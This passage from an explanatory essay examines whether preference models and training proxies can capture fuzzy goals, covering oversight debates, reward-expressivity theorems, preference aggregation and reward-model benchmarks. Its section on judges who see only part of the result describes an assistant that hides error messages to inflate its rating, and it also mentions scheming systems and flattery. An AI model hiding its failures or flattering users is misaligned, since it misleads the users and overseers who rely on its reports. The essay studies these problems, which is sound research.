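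They expect an AI agent's mistakes on such tasks to be harder to spot than a person's, partly because training on approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file scheming_test.py.

Leike is more optimistic. He argues that people only need to build a trustworthy system that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He says they will be able to read and understand the system's work because it is in their own field. He adds that decisions based on research taste take up only a small share of his team's time, and that agents without taste could try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments.

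A reader commenting below his essay disputes the idea that judgement is a small, separate part of the work. An agent writing ordinary research code decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the program, and checking every such decision is impractical. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating an experiment may not reveal them. The shadow evaluations partly support the reader, because the agents' decisions to give up on promising ideas took little time but shaped everything they did afterwards.

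### When is an easier task a good substitute?

If people can't judge work on the true task, developers can train on an easier one and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task a training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

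The two tasks look similar, and a model that predicts the test results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But it may have learned only how models behave during those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty properly, getting better at predicting their results may not help with the true task. To find out whether the skill has carried over, someone has to evaluate the model's work on the true task, which nobody could do reliably in the first place.

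This problem is less serious for the more familiar fuzzy goals. A developer who trains a system on floor plans, hoping it will learn to design pleasant rooms, can ask the people who live in those rooms. The answers may be slow and inconsistent, but the developer can learn from them whether the training worked. With a system that might be scheming, however, waiting to see what happens could be catastrophic.

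### Predicting transfer, or improving supervision

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a training proxy will work. Researchers could practise on problems whose answers they already know. For instance, they could train a model on different proxies and test it on research projects completed after its training data ends.

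The experiments on mathematics show that reliable prediction of transfer is still far off. The amount of transfer depended on whether a model learned by imitation or reinforcement, on its earlier training data, and on whether its reasoning supported its answers. Researchers learned most of this by testing the models after training. A rule that worked for past research projects could also fail for more capable systems or new kinds of question.

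The other way is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer until the disagreement narrows to one point that a person can check. Debate works best when the conclusion depends on a chain of logical steps, because one wrong step is enough to invalidate the argument.

A safety assessment is harder to handle this way because it combines many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues argue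 that existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to account for this kind of dependence between results.

Careful oversight may be too slow and expensive to score every attempt in training, but developers could use it on a small sample of the true task to check whether a training proxy works. A few hundred comparisons might be enough, far fewer than a long training run needs. The judgements would still have to be right, and Leike says his team's research on scalable oversight in 2025 made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

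## Can a learned preference model capture a fuzzy goal at all?

If skill learned on checkable tasks doesn't carry over reliably, developers need a reward for the fuzzy task itself, and they usually get it from a preference model. More data and better judges can improve such a model, but several researchers argue that some of its limits would remain even with perfect data.

The case for preference models rests on an assumption Leike and colleagues made in 2018, that a network can learn a user's intentions much as it learns to recognise a cat. They add that some intentions may have no simple formal statement, which would make learning the only way to specify them and fuzziness a reason to use a preference model.

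The assumption that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough is fairly modest, because the accuracy it needs depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. For example, a system that picks music has fewer ways to cause damage than one that cleans a room. Leike and colleagues accept that neural networks often do badly on unfamiliar inputs, but don't think this makes intentions unlearnable.

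The comparison with cats is limited, though, because people nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. People judging a fuzzy goal may disagree. They may also see only part of the result, and may not know what they want until they have to choose.

### Can one number stand for a goal?

A preference model gives each output a single number. Researchers often justify this with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal.

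Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some goals can't be captured by a Markov reward, a common kind of reward that depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier events. Suppose the goal is for a character on a grid to pick any one of four directions and always walk that way. No reward based only on the character's position and next move makes exactly those four behaviours the best ones.

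Another of their examples works like a painting job. A client wants one warm room and one cool room, and doesn't mind which is which. A robot paints the living room and then the bedroom. After painting each room, it gets a reward that depends only on the room and its colour. The rewards for a warm or cool living room are *W*₁ and *C*₁, and those for a warm or cool bedroom are *W*₂ and *C*₂.

- The acceptable results earn *W*₁ + *C*₂ and *C*₁ + *W*₂.
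- The unacceptable results earn *W*₁ + *W*₂ and *C*₁ + *C*₂.

Both lines add up to the same total, so if the two acceptable results each get the maximum, the two unacceptable ones must get it too.

Goals that no Markov reward can capture aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small simulated environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable Markov reward.

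Scoring the finished flat instead of each room easily solves the painting problem. A preference model that scores a whole reply or design already works this way, so the theorem is mainly a problem for systems that receive a reward at every step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They have to satisfy five conditions:

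- **Completeness:** given any two results, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which she prefers.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
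- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two sequences of events may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ that depends on the step, but can't reverse it.

The first four conditions, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, guarantee that a single number can represent the value of each complete sequence. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into Markov rewards. The client with two rooms violates the fifth condition, because she wants the bedroom cool when the living room is warm, and warm when the living room is cool.

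Scoring the whole result solves her problem, but it doesn't help with goals that break one of the first four conditions. Suppose a planner wants as much science as possible while keeping the average cost of a mission within $2 billion. Plan A costs $2 billion and scores 5 for science. Plan B scores 9 but costs $3 billion, so the planner chooses A. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a small probe, which costs $1 billion and scores 1, will replace whichever plan the planner picks. The average cost is now $2 billion for B and $1.5 billion for A, so both meet the limit. B also has the higher average science score, 5 to 3, so the planner switches to B, which breaks independence.

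*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Bowling and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example of the same kind, studying when Markov rewards can express goals that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk. A developer can approximate a limit by subtracting a large penalty for exceeding it, but has to choose the size of the penalty, which determines how much science would justify breaking the limit.

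Completeness can fail too. A scientist may be unable to say whether a mission to Venus or one to Titan is better, even after the Titan mission becomes 1% cheaper. If the two had been equally valuable, the saving would have made the Titan mission better. A preference model gives equal scores to two options that split the vote evenly, whether people find them equally good or can't compare them.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) urges researchers to be open to other ways of describing goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the results on Markov rewards and leaves a full study of the possible conditions to future work.

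This problem is usually minor in conversation, because if a user can't rank two good replies, either will probably do. It matters more for a space mission, where people ought to choose openly between values and a single score can hide that choice.

People may not find it especially hard to put numbers on what they want when the goal is simple. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), people without AI expertise specified rewards about as accurately as goals, though they strongly preferred specifying goals.

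### Whose preferences does the model learn?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a preference model trained without data on who made each choice ranks outputs by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

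Suppose a developer collects comparisons of three living rooms, one minimal, one ornate and one that mixes the two styles. People's tastes fall into three groups:

- 45% rank them minimal, mixed, ornate.
- 40% rank them ornate, mixed, minimal.
- 15% rank them mixed, ornate, minimal.

| Room | Preferred to minimal | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to ornate | Average | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
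| Mixed | 55% | – | 60% | 57.5% | 15% |
| Ornate | 55% | 40% | – | 47.5% | 40% |
| Minimal | – | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The mixed room gets the highest score, although 85% of people would rather have a different one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives scores of about 0.20 for mixed, −0.07 for ornate and −0.13 for minimal. Training then exaggerates the mixed room's lead. If the starting policy produces all three equally often and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the optimal trained policy produces the mixed room about 90% of the time.

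Whether this is a good compromise depends on how much people like their second choice. Suppose everyone rates their favourite room 10 and their least favourite 0. If they rate their second choice 8, the mixed room has the highest average rating, 8.3. If they rate it 2, the mixed room averages only 3.2, and the minimal room has the highest average, 4.5. Everyone ranks the rooms the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are the same and the preference model can't distinguish the two cases.

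Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more serious case, an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 100 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the rest, who find it annoying. Including it is worth 19.2 points per student on average, but students would vote four to one against it.

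The ranking also depends on which options the developer includes. If the data contain three nearly identical mixed rooms instead of one, the ornate room's average falls to 43.75% and the minimal room's stays at 45%. The minimal room then ranks higher, although 55% of people prefer the ornate one. Raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a favourite's main rival last.

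Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the preference model to predict a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had followed. When the researchers penalised replies with widely spread scores, the model was much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

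For the three rooms, though, the same penalty would favour the mixed room even more, because most people rank it in the middle. There, a wide range of scores is more useful as a sign that the system should ask the client which style she likes.

A personal preference model also uses information about the individual, such as a written profile or a record of earlier choices. In the example, a perfect one would give everyone their favourite room, while the pooled model does so for only 15% of people. But each person can supply only a few comparisons, so the model still has to learn mostly from other people. Personal information can also encourage flattery. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a one-paragraph profile increased undeserved agreement.

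Personal models can't resolve disagreements about something people have to share. A couple has to agree on one living room, and a space agency with money for one mission can't fly every scientist's favourite. Leike and colleagues considered only one system serving one user, so the Borda count result doesn't refute their assumption. But it does limit what developers can conclude from that assumption when they train one model for millions of people.

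### Judges who see only part of the result

Even a single user with clear preferences may reward the wrong behaviour if she can't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. If the user sees no message, she can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failure.

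Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 points to her, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because she also doesn't know what to fix. When she sees no message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values silence at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error makes the result one point worse for her but raises her rating from −5 to −0.6.

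Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a system making the user overestimate the result more than she would with the best possible policy. They use "overjustification" for a system sacrificing some real value to make a good impression. For instance, an assistant might clutter the screen with unnecessary logs so that the user can see it was working.

They proved that if the same events always look the same to the user, any policy that gets the highest possible ratings without being the best must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to what she believes happened. The researchers consider this optimistic because real people are less consistent. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number.

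A developer who knew what the user believed could correct for it, but only in some cases. In the example, her ratings show that silence is worth −0.6 to her. A developer who knows that she thinks in terms of 90% and 10% can write

0.9 × (value of doing nothing) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = −0.6

The values 0 and −6 satisfy this equation, but so do −1 and 3, which would mean she likes hidden failures. Lang and colleagues showed that the user's other judgements sometimes resolve such ambiguity, but sometimes leave enough of it to allow arbitrarily bad policies. In small experiments, they found that modelling the user's beliefs can improve results, but they don't claim to know how to measure those beliefs in practice.

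A simpler remedy, when it is possible, is to show people more of what they are judging. The assistant's developer could give raters the full error log, but a designer can't show a client what six months in a room will be like.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Some philosophers and computer scientists question whether preferences are the right thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values. People often form a preference while choosing, by working out how their values and reasons apply to the options, and a comparison records their choice without those reasons.

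The scientist interviewed for the X-TOS satellite and the PreferenceScene participant who asked for dark brown bedding both worked out what they wanted only after seeing a design. A preference model trained on their first answers would have learned preferences they no longer held.

Preferences can also conflict with the reason someone asked for help. If someone asks for help repairing a friendship and chooses a flattering reply, her choice is poor evidence of her goal, since flattery can make people less willing to make peace.

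Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. A medical assistant, for example, would have to tell a patient about a dangerous symptom even if most patients preferred reassurance.

Judging replies against a standard deals well with flattery, because raters would assess whether a reply meets the standard, not whether they enjoyed it. But somebody has to make that judgement millions of times during training, so developers would probably still need a preference model or a judge model. Standards also leave many choices open. A good designer keeps to the budget and listens to the client, but no professional standard determines whether the client should have the green sofa. The client's preference may be the best guide to that, especially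 if the designer asks again after the client has lived with the sofa.

### A small average error can hide a bad policy

Even if a developer settles whose judgement to use and the judges see everything they need, the preference model will still make some mistakes, and its average error on test data can be a poor guide to the effect of those mistakes. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues measured this effect by regret, the difference between the best average result any policy could achieve and the average result of the policy that training produces.

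"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" proves that, for a given set of data that covers every possibility, a low enough error in the preference model guarantees low regret. But however low a developer sets the acceptable error, some realistic datasets allow a preference model to meet it and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty.

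A simplified example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the best ordinary answer is worth 1 point, and one strange kind of answer is worth nothing. The preference model scores every answer correctly except the strange kind, which it scores at 2. If strange answers make up one in 10,000 test examples, its average error is only 0.0002. But a policy that fully maximises the score will give nothing but strange answers, so its regret is 1.

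If every possible answer makes up at least a share *q* of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any one answer is at most ε/*q*. The answer with the highest score is then at most 2ε/*q* worse than the best one. With *q* = 1/10,000, keeping this gap, called regret, below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005. Most possible replies from a language model are far rarer than one in 10,000, so the guarantee is of little practical use for language models.

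Both results concern the worst case, so they don't show how often training leads to the bad answers, especially if developers keep collecting new comparisons. We need experiments to find out how much a preference model's accuracy matters in practice.

### Does a higher benchmark score mean a better policy?

Developers often compare preference models by their accuracy on a benchmark, which takes much less compute than training a policy with each one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark and tested how well it predicts results. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a preference model must pick one good answer from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

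One part of the benchmark uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A preference model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. This matters for fuzzy goals because a model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a policy to prefer red for no good reason.

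The researchers first used 113 preference models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were much less informative when the researchers used 17 preference models for full reinforcement learning. Very poor preference models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality.

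Some preference models with high scores did badly because they didn't suit the policy. Results fell significantly when the preference model started from a different language model than the policy, or learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They recommend adapting the recipe behind a successful preference model to one's own policy, instead of using the model with the highest score.

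This fits the theory fairly well. Picking the best of 16 answers keeps the policy close to where it started (a KL divergence of about 1.8), so the preference model mostly scores ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers that the benchmark doesn't cover.

A preference model's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how well it works in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best preference models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether preference models can follow individual tastes. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.26 with how they ranked at picking the best of several answers, and 0.37 with how they ranked when used for reinforcement learning. The two benchmarks it was compared with had correlations of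 0.14 or less, but even 0.37 is a weak guide for a developer choosing between models.

Malik and colleagues measured success mostly with automated tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following precise instructions, so their results show how well benchmark accuracy predicts progress on tasks with fairly clear answers. For a fuzzier goal such as good writing, researchers first need to know whether preference models can recognise it.

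### Can preference models recognise good writing?

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Language models wrote all the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to original, engaging work that could be published. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

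Preference models that return a score without writing any reasoning chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that current preference models have mainly learned to detect errors, not to recognise creativity or style.

| Preference model | Reasons before judging? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
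| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The average for plain models includes AceMath, which was designed for mathematics and so predictably judges fiction poorly. Its English results are also almost identical to Skywork-Gemma's in all eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Without the two models' English results, the average rises to 54.7%, still close to guessing.

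Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varied greatly by genre, with AceMath right on only 18.2% of Chinese poems. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so AceMath probably got two pairs right out of only 11, which is too few to show much about its accuracy on poetry.

The annotators' standard may also explain part of the low accuracy. Only four people judged the English texts, after eight hours of training with a rubric that gave the highest marks to originality. Most preference models learn from people who received different instructions and who may like predictable, polished writing. A model could predict those people's choices well and still disagree with the annotators. The experiment shows that these models are a poor proxy for the annotators' idea of good writing, but it can't rule out that another preference model could learn it.

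### Does it help to reason before judging?

Ying and colleagues present the best result in the table, 81.8%, as evidence for preference models that reason first, but it comes from one such model in one language. The six results from reasoning models average about 65%, and in English the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason.

The two smaller reasoning models have the same number of parameters and belong to the same family of preference models, but their English scores differ by 25 points. Both use reasoning, so that can't explain the difference. They started from different language models, and what those had already learned may matter more.

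General language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, little better than plain preference models. Whether a judge could reason before answering had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.08). OpenAI's o3, which does, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*RewardBench 2* shows more clearly where each kind of model is useful. The table compares Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the plain preference model with the highest overall score, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

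| Test | Plain preference model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Relevance to the request | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini was better only at mathematics, where a judge can find a mistake by working through the solution. The plain model did better on most other tests, and at 8 billion parameters it is small enough to score millions of attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, since the two models also differ in size and training. Still, it fits Leike's guess that the fuzzy tasks his team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning.
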